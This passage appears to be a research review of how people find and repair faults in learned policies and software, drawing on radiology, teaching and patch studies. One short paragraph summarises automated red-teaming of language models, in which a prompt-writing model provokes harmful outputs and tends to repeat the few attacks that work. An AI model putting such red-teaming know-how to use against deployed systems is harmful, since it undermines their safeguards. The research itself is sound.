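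Early experiments of this kind with chest X-rays found that the added nodule made radiologists worse at detecting the other abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues repeated the test with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images, half of which contained an abnormality other than the nodule. The nodule had no measurable effect on how well they could tell abnormal images from normal ones, but it made them more reluctant to report anything else. They also spent about as long on each image with the nodule as without it, which is evidence against the idea that they had stopped looking.

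Estimates from hospital records suggest the problem is large. Kim and Mansfield (2014) classified 1,269 errors behind delayed diagnoses and attributed 22% of them to satisfaction of search. But records can't show whether the radiologist would have spotted the second abnormality if it had been the only one. The experiments can test this, and their results have changed over time.

If readers don't stop early, something else must cause the misses. One theory is that finding a target prepares people to see more of the same kind, so they overlook anything different. Another is that remembering the first target uses up some of the attention they need for the second. Cain and Mitroff (2013) found support for the memory theory in a laboratory task where people searched a screen for target shapes. People found more second targets when the first one disappeared or changed to a conspicuous colour after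 they clicked on it. Replacing it with an ordinary distractor didn't help, perhaps because people still had to remember where it had been.

Laboratory studies often measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding another one first. This can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 100 screens each contain a target, which is clear on 50 of them and faint on the other 50. When it is the only target, people find 45 of the clear ones and 15 of the faint ones, or 60% overall. Now add a second, easy target that has no influence on the search. People still find 60 of the original targets, but they find 30 of these before the easy one. On the other 70 screens they find the easy target first, and they go on to find the original target on 30 of those, or 43%. The rate falls only because the comparison leaves out the easiest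 cases, where people found the original target first. Counting all 100 screens, as the X-ray experiments do, avoids this problem.

Some of this carries over to debugging. A developer watching a recording of the robot could become less willing to report a second, doubtful fault after finding an obvious one. Researchers could easily copy the X-ray experiment by planting one fault in a policy, adding a second fault to half the copies, and checking whether people find the first one less often in those copies.

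But a radiologist searches a fixed picture for kinds of abnormality that medicine already knows about, and finishes in minutes. A developer has no complete list of possible faults, and can produce new evidence by running the policy again. One fault can also hide another. If the robot always stops at the puddle, it never reaches the tight corner beyond it, so the recording can't show the second problem. Two failures that look different may also come from the same fault, in which case someone who reports only one of them hasn't missed a second fault.

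It may make sense to fix the first fault before looking for others, as long as the developer then resumes the search. Retraining can change the whole policy, so a list of other faults in the old version might soon be out of date. The early X-ray results are therefore a reason to test for the same effect in debugging, but they can't be used to estimate its size there.

### Do people testing AI models stay near the first failure?

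Some testing tools steer people towards failures like those they have already found. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool for testing language software. The user writes a few tests on a topic, and a language model suggests similar ones. AdaTest runs them and lists failures and near-failures first. The user keeps the good tests, and the language model bases its next suggestions on those.

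In Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments, people found bugs five to ten times as effectively with AdaTest as with earlier methods. This shows that staying near a known failure can be productive. But the number of failing tests doesn't measure how many faults a person has found, because fifty failures might all come from the first fault or from ten different ones.

AdaTest++, by Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), gives people more control over where the search goes. They can ask the language model in their own words for a particular kind of test, so they can switch topics as well as explore one further. In a small study, people who thought aloud as they tested two commercial language models found failures in 26 topics. This breadth suggests that people with a suitable tool don't have to stay where they started. However, the researchers didn't vary the first failure that people saw, so the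 study can't show whether that failure influenced where they looked next.

There is clearer evidence of narrow searching by programs. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful or unwanted behaviour, sometimes by training a second model to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), point out that this second model tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. When they also rewarded it for trying something new, it found a wider range of failures. The original reward did not favour finding new attacks over repeating a reliable one. A person judged by the number of failures they find has a similar incentive, with or without anchoring.

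No published experiment appears to vary which bug people see first when debugging a learned policy. Khanna and colleagues' agent, which has ten known faults, would suit such an experiment, but they used it to test a structured review process. To measure anchoring, researchers could show one group a failure caused by one fault, show a second group a failure caused by a different fault, and give a third group no example. If the groups shown an example find fewer of the remaining faults than the third group, the example has narrowed their search.

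## Structured review, corrected examples and prompts to explain

Besides playing back a failure, a debugging tool can prompt people to explain why the agent failed, have them correct a wrong answer, or give them a hint about the cause. The best-supported addition is a routine that takes people through an agent's decisions one at a time and makes them write down what went wrong. In a controlled experiment, people who followed such a routine found about three times as many faults as people who didn't, though they still missed most of the faults.

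Evidence on the other additions comes mainly from studies of students. Some additions helped them solve problems faster and others helped them remember more a week later, but few did both.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised after-action reviews to debrief soldiers after training, and hospitals and emergency services later adopted them. After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, applies the same idea to an artificial agent. Khanna and colleagues describe seven steps:

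1. A facilitator explains the rules of the setting.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should have happened.
4. The reviewer says what did happen.
5. The reviewer says why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down what they have learned from that decision.
7. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

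A reviewer of the delivery robot might write that it should have taken the detour, that it drove into the puddle, that it may be unable to detect water, and that other wet floors need checking. The reviewer then repeats steps 3 to 6 for the next decision, which makes it harder to stop after finding one problem.

Khanna and colleagues tossed a coin to assign each of their 65 participants to AAR/AI (33 people) or to a comparison group (32). The participants, who knew strategy games but not AI, watched the agent lose a game in two-hour video sessions and looked for "problems" in its play. The game paused at two decisions, and each time everyone predicted the agent's move, watched it and then described it.

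Everyone then saw the same diagram of the agent's reasoning, which contained five of the ten known faults at each pause. Each row showed a move the agent had considered, then the situations it expected to follow and its estimated chance of winning. In one fault, the agent predicted 21 marines, a type of soldier, in a part of the board that could have held at most four.

Unlike the comparison group, participants in the AAR/AI group had to say why the agent had made its move and what they would change, and answer the same set of questions about every problem they reported. They could also label each problem. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

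| Average per person | AAR/AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, faults in predicted situations | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, faults in estimated chances of winning | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

Participants earned half the credit for a fault by marking the right place and half by describing it correctly. A recall of 0.233 is therefore equivalent to finding 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 in the comparison group. The AAR/AI group made about seven more reports per person and earned credit for about 1.5 more faults, or roughly one fault for every five extra reports. The comparison group earned credit for about one fault in every nine reports, so the AAR/AI group did not find more faults just by flagging everything.

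More people in the AAR/AI group found each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. The threefold difference in recall is a better measure of how many more faults they found.

Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Nine of the ten were easier to see than real faults, because the researchers had exaggerated them after participants in pilot tests could rarely find some of the natural versions. Nobody in the comparison group found the fault they left unchanged. Khanna and colleagues think two hours was too short for the task.

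The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer at both pauses. Some of their advantage may come from the extra time, but the experiment can't show how much because it didn't require the comparison group to spend as long. The two groups' workload ratings didn't differ detectably, although about a fifth of participants skipped that questionnaire.

The experiment also can't show which part of the routine helped. Most of the benefit may have come from going row by row, simply because it made people look everywhere. The question about why the agent acted may even have hurt, since looking for an explanation can make people overlook exceptions.

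Some people used the labels only to number their reports, as in "problem2". Others named a concept, such as "bad prediction", "battlefield counting issues" or "nexus health" (a nexus is a player's base). People who used more labels about AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46. The other kinds of label had small negative correlations with scores.

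Naming a concept may help people recognise the same fault elsewhere. But people who understood the diagram better would probably have found more faults and written better labels anyway. The comparison group couldn't write labels, so the study can't separate these explanations.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

Teachers sometimes give pupils a worked answer that contains a mistake, which researchers call an erroneous example, and ask them to find, explain and correct the mistake. For example, a fictional pupil might decide that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits.

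In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) compared this method with ordinary practice among 208 pupils learning about decimals. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the pupils who had corrected mistakes scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in this group outscored about 73% of the other group.

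In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. Again the groups did not differ at first, but the pupils who corrected mistakes did better a week later, though by less than before (0.33 standard deviations). Both groups had to explain their answers, so the advantage seems to come from working on mistakes and not from explaining alone. The pupils who corrected mistakes liked the lessons less, which is another reason not to judge a debugging tool by how much people enjoy using it.

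*More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) found that correcting mistakes was also more confusing and frustrating. Pupils who showed more confusion tended to get lower scores, so the confusion itself didn't seem to help.

The method doesn't always work. *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (Isotani, Adams and colleagues, 2011) tested the method on 255 pupils and found it no better than studying correct solutions or solving problems with support. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises a review of 40 studies in which the benefits depended on prompts, feedback, task complexity and learners' prior knowledge.

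People may also need to learn how to explain a mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from errors?*, compared medical students who explained mistakes in statistics after being trained to do so with others who explained them without training. The average score of the 44 students without training fell from 74.3 in the mid-term exam to 72.5 in the final. The average for the 47 with training went from 78.0 to 77.5, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

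### Teaching people a robot's policy

Narayan (2025) tried the method on learned policies in the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, posted online in 2026. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots chose their routes. One was a taxi that delivered packages on a small grid, where mud carried a penalty and recharge stations earned a reward. The other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes stood in for things like mud so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

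Everyone watched the robots take the best route in several layouts, then practised on new ones. The practice took three forms:

- The control group (14 people) predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group (13 people) predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group (12 people) saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the right one and explained that too.

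Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud after underestimating the penalty for crossing it. Anyone who got a practice question wrong saw the correct route beside their own. All three groups took the same kind of test straight afterwards, and 30 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

Narayan expected erroneous examples to produce the best predictions and the least forgetting, but none of the thesis's six hypotheses held up. The differences between the groups were well within what chance could produce:

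| Measure | p-value, first test | p-value, delayed test | p-value, change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes predicted correctly | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Regret (reward lost compared with the best route) | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the type of practice made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Participants' ratings of how much each practice question improved their understanding didn't differ significantly between types of practice either (p = 0.25), nor did their ratings of how taxing the learning was (p = 0.35).

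In the abstract, however, Narayan writes that the findings suggest better retention. This rests on the group averages, in which the control group got slightly worse at predicting routes between the two tests while the other two groups improved. The trend matches the classroom results, but it can't be distinguished from chance. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group, which hadn't seen any erroneous examples and had lost 5 of its 13 members by the delayed test.

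The study was too small to show that the method doesn't work. Narayan estimates that detecting an effect would take at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done much explaining.

The explanations people wrote did correlate with how well they predicted. Of the 25 people required to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about trade-offs, such as whether a recharge station was worth the extra steps. They generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the robot's goal. As with the labels in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, writing good explanations may have helped people learn, or people who already understood may simply have written better ones.

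Narayan's task also differs from debugging. The robots' policies were the best possible, and the wrong routes were other people's mistaken predictions of what the robots would do. In debugging, the faulty robot itself takes the wrong route. The developer has to work out what kind of rule would produce that route, but correcting the route doesn't identify the rule.

### Counterexamples for people who write the rule

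Computer science students have to find faults in rules when they build finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves it from one state to another, and it accepts the string if it finishes in an approved state. Like a policy, it has to handle cases that its designer never tried.

In *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?*, D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues (2016) gave 377 students four such machines to build for homework. When students submitted a wrong answer, a program told some of them only that it was wrong. It gave others a counterexample, such as a string that their machine accepted but shouldn't have. The rest got a hint, which might describe what their machine really did or suggest which part to check.

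| | Told only right or wrong | Counterexample | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to solve a problem after the first attempt | 394 seconds | 245 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Average attempts per problem | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Optional practice problems abandoned | 44% | 27% | 33% |
| Average score on a final problem with one attempt, out of 10 | 9.67 | 9.71 | 9.67 |

Counterexamples and hints both saved time and helped students persist. Neither significantly changed the number of attempts. The final problem was meant to measure what students had learned, but almost everyone got it right, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning.

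D'Antoni and colleagues warn that a student may treat a counterexample as a special case and fix only that string, leaving the underlying mistake in place. They didn't measure how often this happened. Students who got counterexamples made slightly more attempts, which is consistent with fixing one string at a time, but the difference could be due to chance.

Whether a counterexample or a hint worked better depended on the mistake. One problem asked for a machine that accepts strings containing "ba" exactly twice, and many students built one that accepts "ba" at least twice. The hint described this mistake directly. Half of the 24 students who saw it got their next attempt right, compared with 45% of those who saw a counterexample or nothing. That gap is small, but only 4% of the hint group gave up at this point, compared with 10% of the counterexample group and 22% of the group that saw nothing.

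In another problem, strings that start with "a" must not end with "b". For one common mistake, the program's hint was that the student's machine accepted strings in which "every symbol after the last occurrence of a is an a". This was accurate but confusing. Only 27% of the students who saw it got their next attempt right, compared with 81% of those who saw a counterexample, which was that the machine wrongly rejected "bab". Each group had only 11 students, but the result shows how one clear case can be more useful than an accurate general description. D'Antoni and colleagues later changed the program to give a counterexample whenever the hint would be too complicated.

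A newer experiment found no benefit from counterexamples. Cunha, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, asked 85 students to correct 12 requirements written in Alloy, a logical language that was new to them. Each requirement contained one error. For instance, a rule meant to require one owner for every photo might allow photos with none. Some students saw a counterexample, which was a picture of a case that the faulty rule handled wrongly. Others saw the error highlighted, read a description of what the faulty rule meant, or got no hint. A week later, everyone wrote 12 requirements from scratch without hints.

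| Hint in the first session | Average solved with the hint, out of 12 | Average solved a week later, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| Location of the error | 9.12 | 4.84 |
| Counterexample | 5.42 | 5.89 |
| Description of the faulty rule | 4.75 | 4.95 |

Only the location of the error helped, and the benefit was gone a week later. The differences in the last column could all be due to chance. A technical fault stopped the counterexample from updating in three tasks, but the researchers reached the same conclusions when they excluded the half of the tasks that included those three.

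Cunha and colleagues suspect that beginners found the counterexamples and descriptions too much work to interpret and began to ignore them. These beginners had studied a one-page guide to Alloy for about ten minutes, while D'Antoni and colleagues' students were taking a course on automata. The automata program also tailored its feedback to each new attempt, whereas the Alloy students saw the same picture however they changed the rule.

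Developers can usually rerun a policy after changing it and see new failures, which makes their situation more like the automata homework. But the automata students said they could trace the counterexample through their machine and see where it went wrong. A developer can't trace a failure through a neural network to a faulty part in this way. Because a learned policy seldom has a single faulty place to highlight, a tool usually can't offer the hint that worked best in Alloy either.

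### Combinations that need testing

People might learn more from hints if they also had to explain them. Cunha and colleagues describe an experiment by Marwan, Williams and Price in which programming hints helped students immediately, but only those who also explained the hints in their own words did better on later tasks. When Marwan and Price tested the idea again, the effect on later tasks was inconclusive. In a separate study of students learning Python, adding prompts to reflect on hints improved both immediate and later scores. Nobody seems to have tested hints with such prompts on people debugging a learned policy.

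Showing people cases that contradict their explanation is also largely untested. Johnson and colleagues only proposed it. Amitai and colleagues' tool lets people run their own searches for further clips, but it doesn't look for clips that contradict their explanation.

In AAR/AI, the reviewer writes down why the agent failed, but nothing in the routine tests whether that explanation is right. Before anyone starts a repair, the tool could show several situations where the explanation predicts a failure, including any where the agent succeeded.

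## Fixing conventional software from one failing test

Programmers who repair software from one failing test nearly always get that test to pass, but a pass is weak evidence that the repair is right. In the most informative experiment, about a third of the patches that passed were wrong. Some of these fixed only the case in the test, but more broke something that had worked before. Security teams also report narrow repairs, which attackers have exploited. It is much less clear that the failing test caused any of these problems.

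Conventional software is a good place to study the problem because reviewers can read a patch and work out whether it is correct, which they can't do with a policy retrained on its failures. A plausible patch is any change that makes the failing test pass. It may be a root-cause fix, which removes every failure the fault produces, or a case-specific fix, which removes the tested failure but leaves others from the same fault. It may also cause new failures.

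### Twelve programmers and 27 bugs

In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) asked 11 professional programmers and one researcher to repair 27 real bugs in two widely used programs, find (which searches for files) and grep (which searches for text). The participants didn't know the code, which was about 17,000 lines long for one program and 19,000 for the other.

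For each bug, participants got a short report, the source code, the program's large set of existing tests and a test that failed because of the bug. They had to point out the faulty code, explain how the failure happened and write a patch that passed the failing test. The researchers suggested spending about 45 minutes on each bug. On average, participants reported spending 32 minutes on the diagnosis and 16 on the patch.

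They submitted 290 patches, and 282 of them (97%) passed the failing test. Two of the researchers then reviewed every patch. A patch counted as correct only if it introduced no new errors and no other test would still fail because of the same bug. Only 182 patches (63%) met that standard.

So passing the test was very weak evidence that a patch was correct. A reviewer would have given a patch a 63% chance of being correct before running the test, and only 65% (182 in 282) after seeing it pass. The test was useful during the repair, because participants knew to keep working when it failed. But once they had all worked until it passed, reviewers could no longer use it to tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

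The 108 incorrect patches went wrong in four ways:

| What was wrong | Patches | Share of incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: the patch broke something that had worked | 60 | 56% |
| Incomplete fix: the same bug still caused other failures | 22 | 20% |
| Treating the symptom, such as deleting the check that reported the error | 19 | 18% |
| Incorrect workaround, such as changing a third-party library | 7 | 6% |

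Incomplete fixes, the clearest examples of case-specific fixes, made up 8% of all patches. Including patches that treated the symptom raises the share to 14%. Regressions were more common, at 21%, even though participants had the existing tests to check for them.

A case-specific fix changes too little, while a regression often comes from changing behaviour that should have stayed the same. The delivery robot that always takes the detour has a regression because it does worse on dry days, which testing it at more puddles would never reveal.

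The 63% depends on the reviewers' judgement. *How Developers Debug Software*, a poster about the same experiment, reports 170 correct patches out of 291, or 58%. Only twelve of the 89 people invited finished the experiment, and all the bugs came from two C programs. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but by either count, far fewer patches were correct than passed the test.

### The bug in find

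One of the 27 bugs shows how a patch can cover only the case in the test. The find program's -mtime option selects files by age. Typing -2 after it means less than two days old, +2 means more than two days old, and 2 means exactly two days old. In the faulty version, all three selected the files that were exactly two days old.

The cause was a small piece of bookkeeping:

1. The program calls a function to check whether there is a plus or minus sign in front of the number. The function reads the sign and moves the program's place marker past it.
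2. The program later calls the same function again, without moving the marker back.
3. This time the function starts at the digit, finds no sign, and reports that the user wants an exact age.

A programmer can fix this for both signs by saving the marker's position and restoring it after the first call, or by giving the first call its own copy of the marker.

But at least one participant restored the marker only when the sign was a minus. That patch fixed -2, the example in the bug report, but left +2 broken, even though the report also said that the results were the same with a plus sign. Böhme and colleagues exposed the mistake by testing a new variant of the original failure that used a plus sign.

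### Why a good diagnosis wasn't enough

Participants mostly understood the bugs. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same explanation of a bug, which the researchers treated as correct. Their confidence in it averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who gave a different explanation.

About one diagnosis in six therefore differed from the rest, while more than one patch in three was wrong. Even if everyone with an unusual diagnosis had written a bad patch, this would account for fewer than half of the bad patches. The other bad patches must have come from people who knew what the fault was. This calculation is rough because Böhme and colleagues don't report how often each person's diagnosis and patch were both correct.

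Someone who diagnoses a bug correctly can still write a bad patch, because the diagnosis explains one chain of events and the patch has to work in every situation that reaches the changed code. For example, they can understand how `find` loses the minus sign and still not consider what happens to the plus sign. Knowing the fault also didn't determine the fix. For 18 of the 27 bugs, participants found a correct fix that worked on a different principle from the original developers' fix.

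Some participants altered the failing test until it passed, then compared the two runs to see what made the difference. The same kind of comparison helped people find faults in game-playing agents. For bugs that produced wrong behaviour rather than a crash or a hang, this method appeared in only 31 of 270 descriptions of how participants had worked. The study doesn't report whether people who used it wrote better patches.

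### Machine-made patches as hints

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether suggested repairs help programmers debug. The 95 participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They worked on five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, everyone got a description and the tests, including those that failed.

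Participants received different hints. Some learned only which method, or named block of code, contained the bug. Others saw one of two patches that a repair program had written for each bug. Both patches passed all the tests, but the researchers classed one as good and the other as poor, based on an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students had ranked the patches by how acceptable they were.

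| Hint | Patches submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 48% |
| Good machine-made patch | 116 | 71% |
| Poor machine-made patch | 112 | 33% |

Good patches multiplied the odds of a correct repair by 3.5, after allowing for differences between bugs and participants. The evidence that poor patches do harm is weaker. People who saw them did worse than people who knew only where the bug was, but in the same analysis that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

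One poor but plausible patch was for a program that crashed inside a loop when it tried to use an object that didn't exist. The patch deleted the contents of the loop, which stopped the crash but also stopped the loop from doing its work. People seem to have been suspicious of this patch, since they did as well with it as with only the method's name. A subtler patch may be more dangerous, because running the tests won't expose it.

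The hardest of the five bugs shows a different limit of a failing test. The test showed the line where the program crashed, but the repair belonged five lines earlier, where the original programmer had left out a condition. Nobody who had the method's name or the poor patch fixed the bug correctly, while 70% of submissions made with the good patch were correct.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 63% for find and grep. Tao and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it passed the tests and did the same thing as the original developers' fix. They don't say how many of the others failed the tests, and some participants may not have finished.

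### Repairs that fit the tests too closely

Some repair tools rely almost entirely on tests, which makes their mistakes easy to study. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) examined two of them, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. GenProg makes random changes to a faulty program, keeps and combines the versions that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. TrpAutoRepair tries one random edit at a time. Both build their edits from code already in the program.

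The researchers used 998 faulty programs that students submitted in a beginners' programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the other from a correct solution. This let the researchers repair a program with one set and judge the repair with the other, much as machine learning researchers train a model on some data and test it on the rest.

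Every finished repair passed all the tests used to make it. On a separate set of tests, the median repair from each tool passed 75%. A repair has overfitted if it does well on the tests used to make it but badly on new ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break more tests as to fix them.

One assignment was to find the middle value of three numbers. A student's program was nearly right, but it gave no answer when the third number was the middle one and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it using six tests. Its patch added a rule that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. For 2, 0 and 1, that gives 1, which is correct. For 6, 2 and 8, it gives 8, but the right answer is 6.

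The six tests couldn't reveal this because only 2, 0, 1 had a second number smaller than the first. The original program had failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the repaired program failed two. The student eventually rewrote the conditions and got a general solution.

When the tools had a larger share of the instructor's tests, their repairs did better on the generated tests. Repairs based on the instructor's tests also did better on the generated tests than repairs based on the generated tests did on the instructor's. The instructor had divided the possible inputs into kinds and picked an example of each, which is probably a better way to choose cases than taking whatever comes up first.

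Smith and colleagues also tested the students' own final versions. Many of these passed the instructor's tests but failed some of the generated ones. The students and the tools did not differ significantly, though the quality of the students' repairs varied more. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

The students never saw the instructor's tests. Each time they submitted a program, they learned only how many tests it had run and how many it had passed, and their grade depended on that number. They wrote repairs that didn't generalise even though they had no failing example to mislead them.

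### Security flaws that come back

Some of the best non-experimental evidence on narrow repairs comes from Project Zero, a Google team that studies security flaws. It has tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. People who report a flaw often include a demonstration that triggers it. This demonstration is a failure example that the software's maker can use to check the patch.

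Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* reports that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already public. To exploit some of them, attackers needed to change only a line or two of an earlier attack. Patches for three of the exploited flaws also failed to fix them properly.

Stone says a complete patch must be correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Her main complaint is that companies often block only the route shown in the demonstration and leave other routes to the same flaw open.

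In 2014, for example, developers of the font-rendering library FreeType addressed a flaw in how it handled images inside fonts by adding a check for images that were too large. But the check came after the program had converted the image's height and width to a smaller number format. A huge image's dimensions could lose their leading digits in the conversion and look small enough to pass. Attackers exploited this in 2020. The new patch moved the check before the conversion. Had the check been there in 2014, it would have prevented both problems.

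Counts for 2022 were higher. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days in roughly the first half of the year were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. In two of them, the earlier patch had blocked the demonstrated route but hadn't fixed the cause. In another, the patch for an iPhone flaw checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small, much like the mistake with -mtime. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of 41 were variants.

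At least two of the 17 didn't come from narrow repairs. In those cases, an earlier patch had worked and a later change to the software undid it. The rise from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022 is also hard to interpret. Google suggests that companies may have patched less thoroughly, attackers may have used more variants, or defenders may have become better at detecting and recognising them. Google's review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days but doesn't report how many were variants.

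Stone recommends four kinds of analysis to prevent such repeats. The first is to find the underlying flaw and, if possible, how it was introduced. The second is to search for the same mistake elsewhere in the software. The third is to check the proposed patch against the underlying flaw, not just against the demonstration. A programmer who had done this for -mtime would have asked what the patch did with a plus sign. The fourth is to work out what the flaw lets attackers do and how they use it, so that companies can block the technique as well as the flaw.

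### Did the failing example cause the narrow repair?

These studies show that narrow repairs happen and that a passing test can hide them. They don't establish that people write narrow repairs because they have one concrete case in front of them.

Everyone in the experiments by Böhme and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues had a failing test, and neither experiment included a group that repaired the same bugs from a written description alone. Such a group might have written more general patches or failed to fix the bugs at all. Unfamiliar code and limited time could also explain many of the mistakes, particularly the regressions. The students in the study by Smith and colleagues, who saw no failing case, also wrote repairs that failed new tests.

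The Project Zero counts have a different problem, which is that they measure the share of exploited flaws that were variants, not the share of patches that were narrow. Suppose companies patch 1,000 flaws in a year and only 20 of the patches are narrow. If attackers exploit the gaps left by 17 of those 20, along with 24 unrelated flaws, then 17 of 41 zero-days are variants, although 98% of the patches were sound. Attackers have good reason to look for such gaps because they already know how the original flaw works. The rate of narrow patches could also be higher than the share of variants, since attackers may never exploit many of the gaps.

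The best argument that the example causes narrow repairs is that the repairs match it so closely. The faulty patch for `find` handled the minus sign, which was in the example, but not the plus sign. Companies blocked the route shown in the demonstration but left others open.

But the same pattern would appear even if the example had no effect on how programmers think. Suppose half of the careless programmers forget the plus sign and half forget the minus sign. The test fails for those who forget the minus sign, so they correct their patches, but it passes for the others, who submit theirs. Every careless patch submitted then fits the example, because the test caught the rest. In that case, the harm comes from stopping once the test passes, and hiding the example from programmers wouldn't make them more careful.

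An experiment could separate the two explanations. One group would repair bugs from written reports alone. A second would also see a failing example but couldn't run it as a test, and a third could run it. The researchers would score the patches on hidden variants. The bugs in find and grep would suit this experiment because Böhme and colleagues have already published the reports, the failing tests and new tests that expose many of the wrong patches. If seeing the example narrows people's thinking, the second group should write more case-specific fixes than the first. Only the third group should write more of them if the problem is that people stop when the test passes.

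## Repairing a learned policy from its counterexamples

A developer can retrain a policy until it handles every failure she has collected and still leave the fault in place. This happened with the Go program KataGo, even though its developer had diagnosed the fault correctly. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that an example misled anyone, because the policy may have generalised poorly from its training. No controlled study appears to have measured how often developers remove the root cause when they repair a learned policy.

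### Four ways to repair a policy

If the delivery robot drives into puddles, its developer has up to four options, which differ mainly in how they affect the robot's behavior in situations she hasn't looked at.

- She can add failures to the training data, for instance by starting some practice runs just in front of a puddle. Training then adjusts numbers that the network uses everywhere, so the robot may also change what it does on dry floors. She can't choose how far the change spreads.
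- She can change the reward. With the rewards used earlier, raising the penalty for a puddle from 3 to 10 would cut the average return from going direct to 1.8, below the 2.0 from the detour. A robot that can't see puddles would then learn to take the detour every day, wet or dry.
- She can override the policy with a hand-written rule, such as "if the water sensor is on, take the detour". This is the most predictable repair, because the robot chooses as before whenever the sensor is off. It also does nothing for any puddle that the sensor misses.
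- If a language model controls the robot, she can edit its prompt. The model receives the new line in every run, so the line may affect runs that have nothing to do with water. The model may also apply it too narrowly or ignore it.

An early attack got the Go program KataGo to pass its turn too soon, which ended the game while it was behind under the scoring rules. The attack's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes an override that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside its own territory. This rule dealt with early passing, but the site also has games in which a different attack beats KataGo with the rule switched on.

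### What zero loss on the failures leaves open

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the policy does on the training data. A developer who adds counterexamples is asking the training program to minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{counterexamples}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and $\lambda$ sets how much the counterexamples count compared with ordinary data.

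Recall the robot that stops at puddles because it mistakes bright reflections for holes. The developer adds 20 recordings of it stopping at puddles, each labelled with the correct action. Her ordinary data includes carpets and some real holes but no polished tiles. If the loss is simply the share of cases that the robot gets wrong, retraining could produce any of these policies:

| What the robot does after retraining | Ordinary loss | Loss on counterexamples | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 100 | Failure rate on polished tiles |
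|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every reflection, as before | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 100.01 | 100% |
| Ignores reflections from water only | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Ignores all reflections | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Never stops for anything | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |

The second policy still has the fault and the third doesn't, but their totals are equal. Raising $\lambda$ can't separate them, because $\lambda$ multiplies a loss that is already zero for both. Which one the developer gets depends on factors such as the network's structure and starting point. Adding a run across polished tiles would rule out the second policy, but the robot might still stop at shiny lift doors. The ordinary data protects her from the fourth policy, but only because it happens to include real holes.

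She could end up with the second policy for two different reasons. The examples may have misled her into thinking that water is the problem, so that she collects only examples with puddles and the training does what she asked. Or she may know that reflections are the problem and add runs across the lobby tiles, but the training generalises poorly and the network learns only about those particular tiles.

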